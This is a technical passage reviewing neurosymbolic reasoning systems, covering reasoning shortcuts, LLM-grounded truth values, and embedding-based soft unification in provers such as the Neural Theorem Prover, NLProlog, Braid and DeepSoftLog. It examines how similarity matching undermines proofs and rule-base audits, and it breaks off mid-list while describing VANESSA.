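Developers can look for shortcuts before they train anything. Marconato and colleagues describe a program that estimates how many shortcuts a set of rules and training data allows, assuming that the network handles each concept separately. Takemura and colleagues' *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) addresses whether there are any at all. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between up and down in the rule for the light. Swapping each pair of concepts to see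 whether the answers change can miss some shortcuts, because the answers can stay the same under a longer rotation, in which A takes the place of B, B of C, and C of A, even if every swap changes them. The paper gives a search method that covers these cases, and another method that adds constraints until only the intended reading remains.

If a task has no shortcuts of this kind, a network in DeepProbLog or a similar system that fits the labels as well as possible is guaranteed to have learned the right concepts. Nobody has to examine its internals to confirm this, which supports Krueger's side of the argument with Wentworth. But the guarantee assumes unlimited data, complete and correct rules, and inputs that leave no doubt about which concepts are present. It also doesn't cover networks that fit the labels imperfectly, as most do.

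After training, the simplest test is to compare the network's concepts with the images. Anyone who compared one photograph of a switch with the network's output would see the inverted reading. If nobody has labelled the concepts, developers can train several networks and compare them. If the networks' concepts differ, at least one network has learned a shortcut, but several networks may also have learned the same wrong reading.

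The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. For the light, a single photograph labelled "up" rules out the inverted reading if the network processes every switch the same way. A network that processes whole scenes can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get others wrong, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. In a variant that needs less labelling, the network is given a few typical examples of each concept, called prototypes, and classifies new images by their similarity to these.

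Developers can also change the rules. In the driving task, a rule that red and green lights never appear together makes it harder to confuse pedestrians with red lights, since pedestrians do appear at green lights. This isn't possible for every task, because adding a rule to arithmetic would change what addition means. A second task with the same concepts can help instead. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the two-example digit network should predict products as well as sums, which reduces the number of readings that fit from 60 to four. They write that only the correct reading gets both right, but the network could still swap the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2.

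The remedies have worked best in small artificial tasks, where a shortcut does the least damage. In Marconato and colleagues' survey, concept labels and prototypes each prevented all shortcuts in digit addition and in two sets of visual puzzles, but neither did so in the driving task. Researchers have also tried inferring likely concepts from the labels and encouraging the network to use all its concepts in the driving task, but both remedies failed. Many combinations of remedy and task remain untested.

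### Concepts with extra information in them

Concept bottleneck models, which are networks that score a list of named concepts and then predict the answer from those scores alone, have a related problem. A model that identifies birds might score "brown wings" and "long beak". The scores are usually graded, so the network could give brown wings 0.81 for one species and 0.84 for another. The part that makes the prediction could then learn to tell the species apart by this difference. If so, the score contains information unrelated to wing colour, a problem researchers call leakage.

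Somebody who reads both scores as "probably brown" will misunderstand why the model gave different answers. Correcting a score to 1 also erases the hidden information and may make the prediction worse. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 leaves much less room for leakage but wouldn't correct the inverted switches, whose scores can already be exactly 0 and 1.

### Truth values from a language model

A language model can also determine whether a predicate applies, and then the predicate's name does affect the result. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. When its solver needs the truth value of an atomic formula such as `Nonaddictive(valium)`, it sends the formula to a language model, which tries separately to verify it and to refute it.

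| | Can't refute | Can refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | true | conflicting evidence |
| **Can't verify** | no evidence | false |

The solver uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't make everything provable, so it can keep reasoning when the language model both verifies and refutes a statement. The system also stores each answer and reuses it, because the model might answer differently the next time and the facts in a proof must stay the same.

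Allen and colleagues prove that the system is sound and complete. Soundness means that any conclusion the solver derives holds under every assignment of truth values that makes the premises true, including any that a language model could supply. Completeness means that the solver can derive every conclusion that holds under all those assignments. The proof is short because the model's answers, once stored, are a table that assigns a value to each atomic formula, and the logic already covers every such table.

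For the same reason, the theorems do not show whether the answers are correct. Allen and colleagues write that the theorems do not concern "the quality of the valuations themselves". They would still hold if the system answered each question by tossing a coin and stored the result.

Allen and colleagues therefore measured the answers separately, using 400 statements from each of two question-answering benchmarks, half of them true and half false. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, gave a definite answer for about 59% of the statements, and their average F1 scores on those were 0.70 and 0.74. With a simpler method, which made the models choose between true and false for every statement, the scores were 0.63 and 0.66. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the simpler method, because it included the statements the other method skipped, which were probably harder. The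 theorems give the same guarantees for current models, even though those have far more knowledge than these three.

The system may be more useful for checking a rule base than for supplying its facts. In a test on medication safety, Allen and colleagues wrote 200 facts about drugs and 28 rules, some of them deliberately wrong. One wrong rule was that benzodiazepines, the class that includes Valium, aren't addictive. The rules were logically consistent, so a consistency check would not have found the errors. The solver derived 712 new statements and sent them to GPT-4o, which contradicted 92 of them, including the claims that 25 opioids aren't addictive and that 11 beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The correct facts here are well known, and a model would be less likely to detect an error that is also common in its training texts.

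This kind of check depends on the predicate names. GPT-4o could evaluate `Nonaddictive(valium)` because it has information about Valium, but a model can neither verify nor refute `Addictive(compound7)`, even if compound7 is Valium under another name. A vague predicate can have the same effect. A model with plenty of information about warfarin may still give no definite answer for `Monitored(warfarin)`. Allen and colleagues advise developers to write `CausesLiverDamage` rather than `hepTox`. A team could therefore change the system's conclusions by renaming predicates, without altering the logical content of any rule.

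## How matching by embedding similarity works inside a prover

Predicate names also affect the result in a prover that matches symbols by similarity. Developers accept this because exact unification can't match `father` with `dad`. It also can't apply the hang-up rule to "Hanging up on my cousin", because the rule has `hang-up` and `someone` where the example has `hanging` and `person`.

### Scoring a match and a proof

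Chanin and Hunter kept Robinson's 1965 unification procedure and changed one thing. Where the original checks whether two predicates or two constants are identical, theirs computes a score between 0 and 1 from the cosine of their embeddings:

`score = (cosine + 1) / 2`

In the graph-paper example, "father" and "dad" have a cosine of 0.96 and so score 0.98. "Father" and "gift" are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0, but they still score 0.5. A threshold score of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees.

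To match two formulas, the prover does the following:

1. It scores the two predicates against each other.
2. It fills in the variables, which can take any value without lowering the score.
3. It scores each remaining pair of constants.
4. It keeps the lowest of these scores, and the match succeeds if that is above the threshold.

A proof's score is the lowest score of any of its steps, and the prover searches for the proof with the highest score. If identical names scored 1 and different names scored 0, this would be ordinary unification.

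Suppose that "hang-up" and "hanging" have a cosine of 0.90, and "someone" and "person" 0.84. (These numbers are invented.) The hang-up proof then goes through:

| The rule requires | The situation supplies | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hang-up(h)` | `hanging(h)` | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| `ARG2(h,S)` | `ARG2(h,p)` | same name | 1 |
| `someone(p)` | `person(p)` | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The proof scores 0.92, so the prover concludes `BAD(h)` if the threshold is 0.9. It cannot draw that conclusion from the same rule and facts if the threshold is 0.925, the value Chanin and Hunter used in one of their experiments.

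Only the lowest match score counts, so a proof with ten doubtful matches at 0.92 scores the same as a proof with one. Some provers multiply the scores instead, which gives ten such matches a score of 0.43.

Chanin and Hunter published their prover as tensor-theorem-prover. Users can set the matching threshold (0.5 by default) and supply their own similarity function. The example function in the documentation divides the distance between two embeddings by the sum of their lengths. Identical embeddings therefore score 0 and opposite ones score 1, which is the reverse of what a similarity function should return. With the default threshold, `father` would match `gift` (0.71) but not `dad` (0.14). Reading every formula in the rule base would not reveal the error, because the formulas themselves are correct.

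### Learning the embeddings from facts

Logic programmers loosened unification well before neural networks became common. *NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) credits the idea of weak unification to a 2002 paper by Maria Sessa. In Bousi∼Prolog, a later system of this kind, users typically specify how similar two symbols are themselves (Maene and De Raedt, 2023, *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*). People can read and correct these similarities much as they can a list of bridging rules.

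The Neural Theorem Prover replaced the list with embeddings that the system learns. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, scored two symbols by the distance between their embeddings u and v:

`score = e^(−|u − v|)`

Identical embeddings score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. Unlike the cosine, the score depends on the lengths of the arrows. "Father" at (4, 3) and "dad" at (3, 4) score only 0.24, but arrows a fifth as long in the same directions would score 0.75. A score of 0.75 in one prover therefore can't be compared with 0.75 in another.

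The embeddings start out random. During training, the prover hides a known fact, such as that Abe is Bart's grandfather, and tries to prove it from the others. Training adjusts the embeddings to raise the proof's score. The program also makes false facts by swapping in random names, and training lowers the scores for those. Symbols that play similar parts in the facts, such as `grandfatherOf` and `grandpaOf`, should end up with embeddings that are close together, so a rule about one also works for the other.

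The prover can also learn new rules. A developer supplies a template with unnamed predicates:

`s(X,Z) ∧ t(Z,Y) → r(X,Y)`

Here `r`, `s` and `t` are embeddings without names, and training moves them around like the rest. Afterwards, a program labels each one with the nearest predicate that has a name. On a dataset about geography, one learned rule came out as:

`neighborOf(X,Z) ∧ neighborOf(Z,W) ∧ locatedIn(W,Y) → locatedIn(X,Y)`

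In words, the rule is that a country is in the same region as its neighbours' neighbours. Rocktäschel and Riedel's confidence score for it is 0.32, the lowest similarity between any of its embeddings and the name given to that embedding. At least one of the names is therefore a rough fit. The rule as written is the closest available description of what the prover uses, and the confidence score measures how close it is.

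The Neural Theorem Prover has no similarity threshold for a match, so any two predicates with the same number of arguments match to some degree. An exact prover can abandon most attempts at the first mismatch, but the Neural Theorem Prover has to consider nearly every combination up to a set proof length. This restricted it to small sets of facts.

### A false synonym in place of a rule

Rocktäschel and Riedel judged their prover mainly by how well it predicted missing facts. In *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, de Jong and Sha (2019) tested whether it learned the right rules. Nobody knows for certain which rules hold in real data, so they generated artificial data with a known rule built in. In each of 50 runs, they gave the prover three templates of the right shape and checked whether training had turned any of them into the true rule.

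The prover found the rule in about half the runs when the rule had one condition, but in at most 4% of runs when it had two. It still predicted facts fairly well. With a two-condition rule about properties of single things, it ranked a true fact above a false one about 81% of the time.

De Jong and Sha explain this with an example about siblings. Suppose the data record that Emily has a brother and a sibling. A prover can derive the second fact from the first in two ways. It can use a rule that anyone with a brother has a sibling, or it can match `HasSibling` with `HasBrother` as if they were synonyms.

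Each training step improves only the proof that currently scores highest, and within that proof only the weakest match. If the proof that treats two predicates as synonyms happens to start with the highest score, training moves their embeddings closer together and raises that score further. The rule's embeddings are never updated, so the proof that uses the rule never overtakes it.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When de Jong and Sha started the most promising template's embeddings at half their original distance from the right answer, the prover found the two-condition rule in 90% of runs, compared with none otherwise. They also changed the training to improve several proofs at once, including the best ones of each kind, which raised the success rate for two-condition rules to 92%. For three-condition rules, the best version's success rate was still only 64%.

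The false synonym causes errors because the rule about brothers works in only one direction, while a match works in both. A person whose only sibling is a sister would get a high score for having a brother. A reader of the rule base wouldn't see this error because it is in the embeddings. In *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2025) still call training these provers a significant challenge.

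### Matching sentences and using context

NLProlog avoids some of the training by starting with embeddings that another network learned from large amounts of text. It also needs no translator, because when a sentence mentions two named things, the rest of the sentence becomes the predicate that connects them. For example, "Socrates was born in Athens and his father was Sophronicus" gives a fact about Socrates and Athens whose predicate is "ENT1 was born in ENT2 and his father was Sophronicus". NLProlog then uses a sentence embedding to determine how well this predicate matches the one in a rule.

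Weber and colleagues use the same score as Chanin and Hunter, but with a threshold of 0.5, the score of two embeddings at a right angle. The threshold is there mostly to save time. Once the prover finds a proof, it raises the threshold to that proof's score, because only a better proof could change the answer.

NLProlog matches the names of things as well as predicates, and its accuracy depended mostly on matching the names. On MedHop, a set of questions about which drugs interact, it answered 65.8% correctly. That fell to 64.3% without any rule templates, and to 37.1% without the small network that adjusts the embeddings of drugs and proteins. Weber and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning takes place in these embeddings.

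In one proof, NLProlog established that a concert hall was in Russia by treating the hall and Saint Petersburg as the same thing. The answer is right, but the same match could also prove something false, such as that the hall has a mayor. Weber and colleagues examined 55 questions that NLProlog got wrong and a rival network got right. In 49% of them, NLProlog had matched the wrong things, for example by choosing a record label because it came from the same country as the artist.

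In these systems, two symbols get the same score wherever they occur, but in Braid the score can depend on the situation. *Braid* (Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci, 2020) illustrates this with a children's story in which Zoey puts her plant near a sunny window, and the question is why she places it there. Braid matches `put` with `place` and scores the match higher because both actions involve the same person, plant and window.

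This match appears on its own line in the proof with its score of 0.9, which helps someone looking for an error see the doubtful step. Kalyanpur and colleagues add that users can mark a single match as wrong, and that Braid will use the correction to train its matching function. However, the line doesn't show where the 0.9 came from.

Braid also uses a neural network to write missing rules. Three of the seven rules in the proof about Zoey's plant came from this network, including the rule that having a plant makes Zoey want it to be healthy. Kalyanpur and colleagues point out that people can read these rules, unlike NLProlog's learned ones, whose predicates are embeddings. But nobody can audit them in advance, because the network writes them while Braid is working on a question. Braid multiplies the scores in a proof, and those printed in this one multiply to about 0.33, before including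 Braid's confidence in the facts. Braid answered 60% of 50 questions about ten stories correctly, compared with 38% for the best existing systems at the time.

### Treating the scores as probabilities

Maene and De Raedt trace several problems with the Neural Theorem Prover to the way it combines scores. They illustrate this with their version of the alarm program. A landslide has probability 0.1 and an earthquake has probability 0.2. Either one sets off the alarm, and Mary hears it with probability 0.5.

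The Neural Theorem Prover scores each proof that Mary calls by the lowest number in it, which is 0.1 for the landslide and 0.2 for the earthquake. It then takes the higher score, so its answer is 0.2. Multiplying the numbers within each proof, as probability theory requires, gives 0.05 and 0.10. Their sum, 0.15, counts the cases with both a landslide and an earthquake twice, and correcting for this gives the right answer, 0.14.

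Maene and De Raedt's system, DeepSoftLog, calculates in this second way and treats each similarity match as one more uncertain fact. If `landslide` matches `earthquake` with a score of 0.5, the probability of any proof that relies on the match is multiplied by 0.5. Every proof affects the total, so training can improve all of them and is less likely to get stuck in the way de Jong and Sha described.

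Multiplying match scores also allows for in-between cases. In their example, white and grey score 0.5, as do grey and black, while white and black score only 0.25. If a chain of matches instead took the lowest score among its matches, going from white to black through grey would score 0.5, more than matching them directly. To prevent that, the direct score would have to be at least 0.5, and grey would be no closer to white than black is.

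In DeepSoftLog, the programmer marks which symbols can match by similarity, and all the others have to match exactly. This could help auditors a lot, because a rule without marked symbols works as it would in an ordinary prover.

On the hardest of three geography tasks, DeepSoftLog scored 97.9 out of 100, against 56.7 for the Neural Theorem Prover. When Maene and De Raedt put the lowest-score method back into DeepSoftLog, its score on the middle task dropped from 97.7 to 23.7. The method alone can't explain the drop, since the Neural Theorem Prover also uses it and scored 87.4 on that task.

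Exact probabilities can take far too long to compute. Considering only the few best proofs saves time but brings back the old training problem. It is also unclear what these probabilities refer to. An earthquake is never a landslide, so a similarity score of 0.5 between the two doesn't mean that an earthquake is a landslide half the time. *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence in Logic Programs* (Maene and Tsamoura, 2025) proposes assigning a probability to each way of dividing the whole set of symbols into groups of equivalents, because pairwise similarity breaks a basic law of equivalence.

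### From a rule of thumb to an averaged embedding

The Neural Theorem Prover and Braid accept only rules whose conclusions are not negated, but many social rules have the conclusion `¬GOOD`, so Chanin and Hunter combined similarity matching with resolution, which also allows negated conclusions.

Their dataset of 290,000 rules of thumb pairs each rule with a situation it applies to. "It is wrong to be jealous of your partner", for example, goes with "being jealous of my gf". To decide whether a rule applies, the system goes through five steps:

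1. A neural parser turns the rule and the situation into graphs in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR).
2. RoBERTa supplies an embedding for each word, and the system attaches it to the matching node of the graph.
3. The system makes simplified versions of both graphs by merging nodes.
4. It converts every version into formulas.
5. The prover tries to derive each of the four possible verdicts.

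AMR removes some differences in wording. It leaves out tense, articles and the distinction between singular and plural, and it treats nouns and verbs alike. "The boy desires the girl to believe him" and "The boy has a desire to be believed by the girl" therefore have the same graph.

AMR uses a number to mark which sense of a word is meant, as in `go-02`. Chanin and Hunter found that parsers tend to mix these numbers up, so they removed them. Their similarity function first checks whether two predicates have the same name, and if they do, it gives them a score of 1 without comparing their embeddings. Without the numbers, "running a marathon" and "running a company" would both contain `run`, and the two predicates would match perfectly, even though RoBERTa's context-dependent embeddings might have told them apart.

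Role names such as `ARG2` have no embeddings, so they have to match exactly. If the parser gives the cousin a different role from the one in the rule, the proof fails however similar the words are.

### Merging

Differences in structure are harder to handle than differences in wording. One of Chanin and Hunter's rules, "You shouldn't be friend with your ex's family members", is paired with the situation "being friends with my ex's sister". An exact prover would need the added fact that a sister is a family member. A similarity prover can match single words, but "family members" and "sister" don't break down into the same number of parts.

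The merging step gets around this by replacing a node and everything below it with a single new node, whose embedding is the average of the embeddings it replaces. In "Hanging up on my cousin", the graph below the act of hanging up contains a person, a family relationship, the speaker and the word "cousin". The system can collapse these into `MERGE(p)` and compare its embedding with that of `someone`.

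A person can't tell what a `MERGE` predicate means by reading it. As Chanin and Hunter define it, a merged node keeps its label and its average embedding, but not the words that went into it. A proof that uses `MERGE` shows that something about `p` matched `someone` with a certain score. To find out what matched, a person would have to go back to the sentence and work out which words were merged.

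The average can also mislead. On the graph paper, "dad" is at (3, 4) and "gift" is at (−3, 4). If a program merges "dad's gift", the result is at (0, 4), halfway between them. Its cosine with each word is 0.8, so its score with each is 0.9. The phrase refers to a gift, but the average is as close to "dad" as it is to "gift".

Chanin and Hunter restrict merging in four ways. A merge can't combine more than a set number of embeddings. It can't start too close to the top of the graph, and in their experiments the top node always stayed intact. It can't remove a negation, because "a man who is not small" would otherwise turn into an average of "man", "not" and "small". And it can't absorb something that another part of the sentence refers to, such as the boy in "The boy wants the girl to believe him".

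They illustrate merging with a rule about being nice to dogs and a situation about being nice to a white dog, where "white" adds an extra node. Merging isn't really necessary here, because the dog's color is one more fact about the situation, and extra facts never stop a prover from applying a rule. Merging makes a difference when the rule has a part that the situation lacks, or when the two graphs arrange similar parts differently.

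### The test on 10,000 pairs

To test the system, Chanin and Hunter drew 10,000 rules at random, each with its own situation from which the prover should derive the rule's verdict. They also paired each situation with another randomly chosen rule, whose verdict the prover should not derive. Precision is the share of the system's matches that were correct, and recall is the share of the genuine pairs that it matched.

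A higher threshold raised precision and lowered recall, and values near 0.9 worked well. In a second experiment, Chanin and Hunter kept the threshold at 0.925 and varied how many embeddings a merge could combine. Recall improved considerably as they raised the limit to six, and precision changed little.

They then sorted the pairs by how much of their graphs the system could merge away. The measure compares the largest and smallest versions of a graph:

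`1 − (nodes in the smallest version − 1) / (nodes in the largest version − 1)`

A graph with nine nodes that can shrink to three scores 75%, and one that can shrink to a single node scores 100%. A pair's score is the lower of its two graphs' scores. Recall was very low for pairs that allowed little merging and rose steeply as more merging was possible. Above about 80%, it exceeded precision, which dropped slightly at the top of the range.

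Some of this rise may occur because sentences that merge easily contain fewer negations and cross-references and may be easier anyway. But recall also rose in the second experiment, where the sentences stayed the same and only the limit changed. The system did better when it had less logical structure to match. The closer a rule's condition and a situation each come to being a single node, the more the result depends on comparing averaged embeddings, which a program could do without any logic. Chanin and Hunter didn't test such a program, so it isn't clear how much the formulas contributed.

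The wrong pairs in this test were also easy to reject. The paper's example pairs the situation about the ex's sister with "You should always give gifts to people for their birthday", which has almost nothing in common with it. A harder test would pair the hang-up rule with "Hanging out with my cousin". The parser had already reduced "hanging up" to `hanging` in the original situation, so the prover might treat the two as much the same.

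Even rare errors would be a problem with the full rule base. The test gave the prover one rule and one situation at a time, and half of the pairs were genuine matches. A system that used all 290,000 rules would compare each situation with hundreds of thousands of rules that don't apply. If it wrongly matched only one in 1,000 of them, it would derive about 290 unfounded verdicts per situation.

The criterion for a correct match is also a problem. One of the paper's sample pairs is the rule "It's bad to be an enabler of harmful behavior" and the situation "not wanting to enable my grandparents hurting themselves". The rule is relevant, but the person is doing the opposite of what it condemns. The test still counts the pair as a success if the prover derives `BAD`. A system that handled "not" correctly would fail this case, which would lower its recall.

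Because more merging gave better results, Chanin and Hunter propose a version that can merge across negations and cross-references. On their test, that could raise recall even if it did so by dropping the "not".

They also acknowledge that the system handles only one sentence at a time, since a longer description would require it to work out who "she" or "they" refers to, and that it can't combine several rules in one argument. They single out antonyms as a particular weakness. A rule about gifts that aren't too big should apply to a small gift, but the prover has no good way to get from "small" to "not big".

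Chanin and Hunter suggest adding a rule such as `big(X) → ¬small(X)` when it's needed. That rule lets the prover infer "not small" from "big" and "not big" from "small", which is what the example requires. But the rule would not stop the prover from matching `big` directly with `small`. The two words appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings may well be close.

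## What similarity matching does to proofs and audits

In exact logic, the rules and facts alone determine what follows. When a prover matches by similarity, its conclusions can also depend on its embeddings, so several guarantees of exact logic no longer hold.

### Opposites that match

Similarity matching can make a true fact and a correct rule contradict each other. Chanin and Hunter suggest the rule `big(X) → ¬small(X)` for antonyms. Suppose that a situation contains a big gift, `big(g)`, and that the similarity score for "big" and "small" is above the threshold. The prover derives `¬small(g)` from the rule, but it can also match `small(g)` with `big(g)`, which produces the contradiction. A refutation prover can then prove any query, unless it accepts only proofs that use the query's denial.

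Opposites often have similar embeddings. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper on a very large network of Turkish synonyms, notes that "hot" and "cold", or "cat" and "dog", can look as similar as true synonyms. A similarity prover uses a similarity threshold to find synonyms, and such pairs make that threshold unreliable.

Whole sentences have the same problem. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get a high cosine similarity. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of the two instead gave 0.98. NLProlog is especially exposed to this problem because its predicates are whole sentences with the names taken out. Logical forms that keep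 the ¬ outside the predicate are safer, but words like "refuse" and "forbid" still carry a negation inside it.

Language models do represent the difference between synonyms and antonyms. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) recovered it by probing the models' internal activity, but found cosine similarity a poor guide. In one model, Pythia, cosine separated the two slightly at the first layer and not at all after that. Developers can train an embedding model further on examples of negation, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* proposes. This could move opposites apart, but cosine similarity would still be the same whichever order the two texts were compared in.

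### Similarity has no direction

The cosine of two embeddings is the same in either order, but entailment often holds in only one. Every dog is an animal, and not every animal is a dog. Suppose that a hotel has two rules:

- `animal(X) → off-beds(X)`
- `dog(X) → needs-lead(X)`

One guest brings Rex, recorded as `dog(rex)`. Another brings Tom, a cat, recorded as `animal(tom)`. If "dog" and "animal" have a similarity score of 0.93 and the threshold is 0.9, the prover correctly applies the rule that animals must stay off the beds to Rex, but wrongly applies the rule that dogs need a lead to Tom. No threshold can allow the first match and block the second, because they have the same score. The bridging rule `dog(X) → animal(X)` would allow only the first.

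Matching can also confuse which person has which role in a relation. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) shows how the Neural Theorem Prover can derive `child(bob,an)`, that Bob is An's child, from `mother(an,bob)`. The conclusion is correct, but one of its two derivations matches `child` with `mother` and Bob with An. The false conclusion `child(an,bob)` needs only the first match, because its names are in the same order as in `mother(an,bob)`. By this route, it scores at least as high as the true conclusion.

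A predicate name can be ambiguous even when it matches exactly. Weber and colleagues point out that a query with the predicate `parent` could be read as "Whose parent is X?" or "Who is X's parent?" NLProlog therefore learns separate embeddings for the predicates in rules and queries and for those in facts. The model can then learn one reading during training, but a person who sees `parent` in a rule can't tell which.

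### A tautology that changes the answer

Similarity also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose that the embeddings of three predicates, `a`, `b` and `c`, are arrows at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Chanin and Hunter's formula gives these scores:

| Pair | Angle | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` and `b` | 30° | 0.866 | 0.933 |
| `b` and `c` | 30° | 0.866 | 0.933 |
| `a` and `c` | 60° | 0.5 | 0.75 |

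The threshold is 0.9, the only fact is `a(k)`, and the query is `c(k)`. The prover compares `c` with `a`, gets 0.75, and fails.

Now somebody adds the rule `b(X) → b(X)`. This is a tautology, which is true whatever `b` means. The prover tries again:

1. The goal `c(k)` matches the rule's conclusion, `b(X)`, with X = k and a score of 0.933.
2. The rule's condition, `b(k)`, becomes the new goal.
3. `b(k)` matches the fact `a(k)` with a score of 0.933.

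The lowest score is 0.933, so the prover has proved `c(k)`.

In exact logic, a tautology never affects which conclusions follow, and many provers delete tautologies to save time. Here, deleting one would change the answer. An auditor who checks whether each rule is true would approve `b(X) → b(X)`. Real rule bases may not contain bare tautologies, but a definition has the same effect. With the two rules `b(X) → d(X)` and `d(X) → b(X)`, the prover can get from `c` to `a` in the same way, with one more step.

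The same three arrows also break the cut rule, which guarantees that adding an already proved conclusion doesn't make anything new provable. From `a(k)`, the prover can prove `b(k)` without any rule. If it saves `b(k)` as a fact, it can then prove `c(k)`, which it couldn't before. So in a system that stores its results, an answer could depend on which questions people asked earlier. *Fuzzy Logic Programming based on Weak Unification* (Julián-Iranzo, 2024) gives a similar example and calls the cut property "necessary for a reasonable logical consequence relation".

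Two rule bases with exactly the same logical content can also give different answers. Maene and De Raedt prove this for the Neural Theorem Prover with a program about equality. Suppose that `a`, `b` and `c` are now the names of things, with the same embeddings as before, and that the facts include `p(a)`, `p(b)` and `p(c)`. One version of the program has a general rule:

`p(X) → eq(X,X)`

The other lists the rule's consequences as facts:

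`eq(a,a)`, `eq(b,b)`, `eq(c,c)`

With the first version, the query `eq(a,c)` scores 0.75 because the prover has to match `a` with `c`. With the second, the prover can match the query with `eq(b,b)`, which raises the score to 0.933.

### Possible repairs

One fix is to require the scores to carry over, so that `a` and `c` score at least as high as the weaker link between them. Julián-Iranzo objects that this misrepresents vague words. If "young" matches "middle" at 0.38 and "middle" matches "old" at 0.53, then "young" would have to match "old" at 0.38 or more. Bousi∼Prolog, the language Julián-Iranzo works on, doesn't require this by default. The older unification algorithm could miss valid matches when scores didn't carry over, and *Proximity-based Unification* describes a new one that handles these cases properly.

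Multiplying the scores isn't enough either. In the tautology example, 0.933 × 0.933 is 0.87, so the detour through `b` still beats the direct match at 0.75. The repair in DeepSoftLog, Maene and De Raedt's system, also changes the score itself, to e raised to minus the distance d between two embeddings. Multiplying such scores adds up the distances:

`e^(−d(a,b)) × e^(−d(b,c)) = e^(−(d(a,b) + d(b,c))) ≤ e^(−d(a,c))`

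The inequality holds because a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If distance is measured as an angle, the detour through `b` scores the same as the direct match, so adding the tautology does not raise the score. When Maene and De Raedt used a score that is higher for detours, the result on one geography task fell from 97.7 to 28.3.

This repair removes the dependence on how the rules are written. But "dog" still matches "animal" as well as "animal" matches "dog", because distance is symmetric too.

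### Scores over long proofs

A proof with five matches that each score 0.93 still scores 0.93 under the minimum rule. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0.93⁵, or about 0.70.

The minimum rule ignores errors that build up. Six steps of 30 degrees turn an arrow to point the opposite way. With suitable rules in between, the prover could go from the first arrow to the last with a score of 0.933, although comparing those two arrows directly gives a score of 0.

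Multiplication penalises length even when nothing is wrong. Twenty matches at 0.98 give 0.67, which is lower than a single doubtful match at 0.70.

Which method is better depends on what a score means. A score is computed from the angle between two vectors, and nothing guarantees that matches with a score of 0.93 are correct 93% of the time. Even if they were, the probability that all five matches are correct would depend on how their errors are related. It would be 0.70 if the errors were independent, but could be as high as 0.93 if they always occurred together and as low as 0.65 if they never did. An auditor therefore can't make a system's conclusions 90% likely to be correct just by setting the threshold to 0.9.

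### New words for the same rule

Exact logic passes McDermott's renaming test because every proof still holds when names are changed consistently, but with similarity matching, a change of wording can reverse a verdict.

In the invented scores for "Hanging up on my cousin", `hang-up` matched `hanging` at 0.95 and `someone` matched `person` at 0.92. The proof fails at a threshold of 0.925 because the second match is too weak. An editor might then rewrite the rule as "It's rude to hang up on a person." The meaning is the same, but the rule's last condition is now `person(S)`, which matches exactly. If the embedding of "hang up" stays roughly the same, the proof's score rises to 0.95, and the system classifies the act as rude when it previously gave no verdict. The editor would have no reason to expect this from a small improvement in style.

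### What an auditor would have to check

When a system uses similarity matching, an auditor can no longer tell from the rule base alone what the system can conclude. The auditor also needs the embeddings, the similarity function, the threshold and the method of combining scores.

Auditing the matches is a lot of work but possible if every predicate has one fixed embedding. A program can compare all the predicates and print the pairs that score above the threshold. A rule base with 1,000 predicates has 499,500 pairs. If 1% of them match, the list has about 5,000 entries. Each match works in both directions, so the list represents almost 10,000 unwritten bridging rules.

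No such list can be complete when embeddings depend on context, as they do in Chanin and Hunter's system, because every new situation brings new embeddings. "Hanging up on my cousin" and "Hanging up my coat" could both produce the formula `hanging(h)`, but with different embeddings, so one might match `hang-up` in the rule while the other doesn't. Context is useful because it allows this distinction, but it also means that an auditor who has tested a word in one sentence can't be sure how it will behave in the next. Merged nodes add more embeddings, which are averages of existing ones.

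Replacing the embedding model can change the system's behaviour without changing any formula, because models differ in which terms they score as similar. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared how models respond to negation and to small additions that don't change the meaning, and found that some could not tell the same concept from a different one. Suppose that a new model gives "hang-up" and "hanging" a cosine of 0.75 instead of 0.90. Their score falls from 0.95 to 0.875, and at a threshold of 0.9 the hang-up rule no longer applies to the cousin. Other pairs may start to match. Comparing the old and new rule bases would show no differences.

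An audit is valid only for one combination of rule base, embedding model and threshold. After an upgrade, somebody has to repeat the audit, or at least rerun a large set of test cases and check every verdict that changed.

### Making each match a visible step

Defenders of neural matching have a good answer to much of this criticism. The problems come from matches that are hidden and symmetric, and a system can avoid both faults while still using a neural network to connect different words.

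To make matches visible, developers can list them in advance. In Bousi∼Prolog, they write an equation for each pair of symbols that may match. Julián-Iranzo's example is a program for finding teachers. John has a degree in physics and likes teaching it, and the same goes for Mary and chemistry. Nobody in the program has a degree in maths, so an exact query for a maths teacher finds no one. With these equations, it finds John at 0.8 and Mary at 0.6:

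- `physics ∼ maths = 0.8`
- `physics ∼ chemistry = 0.8`
- `chemistry ∼ maths = 0.6`

But somebody has to write the equations, which brings back the problem with bridging rules.

The alternative is to let a network propose the matches and to record each one in the proof. VANESSA does this, and it also replaces similarity with textual entailment, which does have a direction. Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, built it to check language models' reasoning. It works in three stages:

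1. A parser and a set of hand-written patterns split each sentence at words like "and", "or" and "if". The pieces stay whole, so "Alex plays football" becomes the single symbol `Alex_plays_football`.
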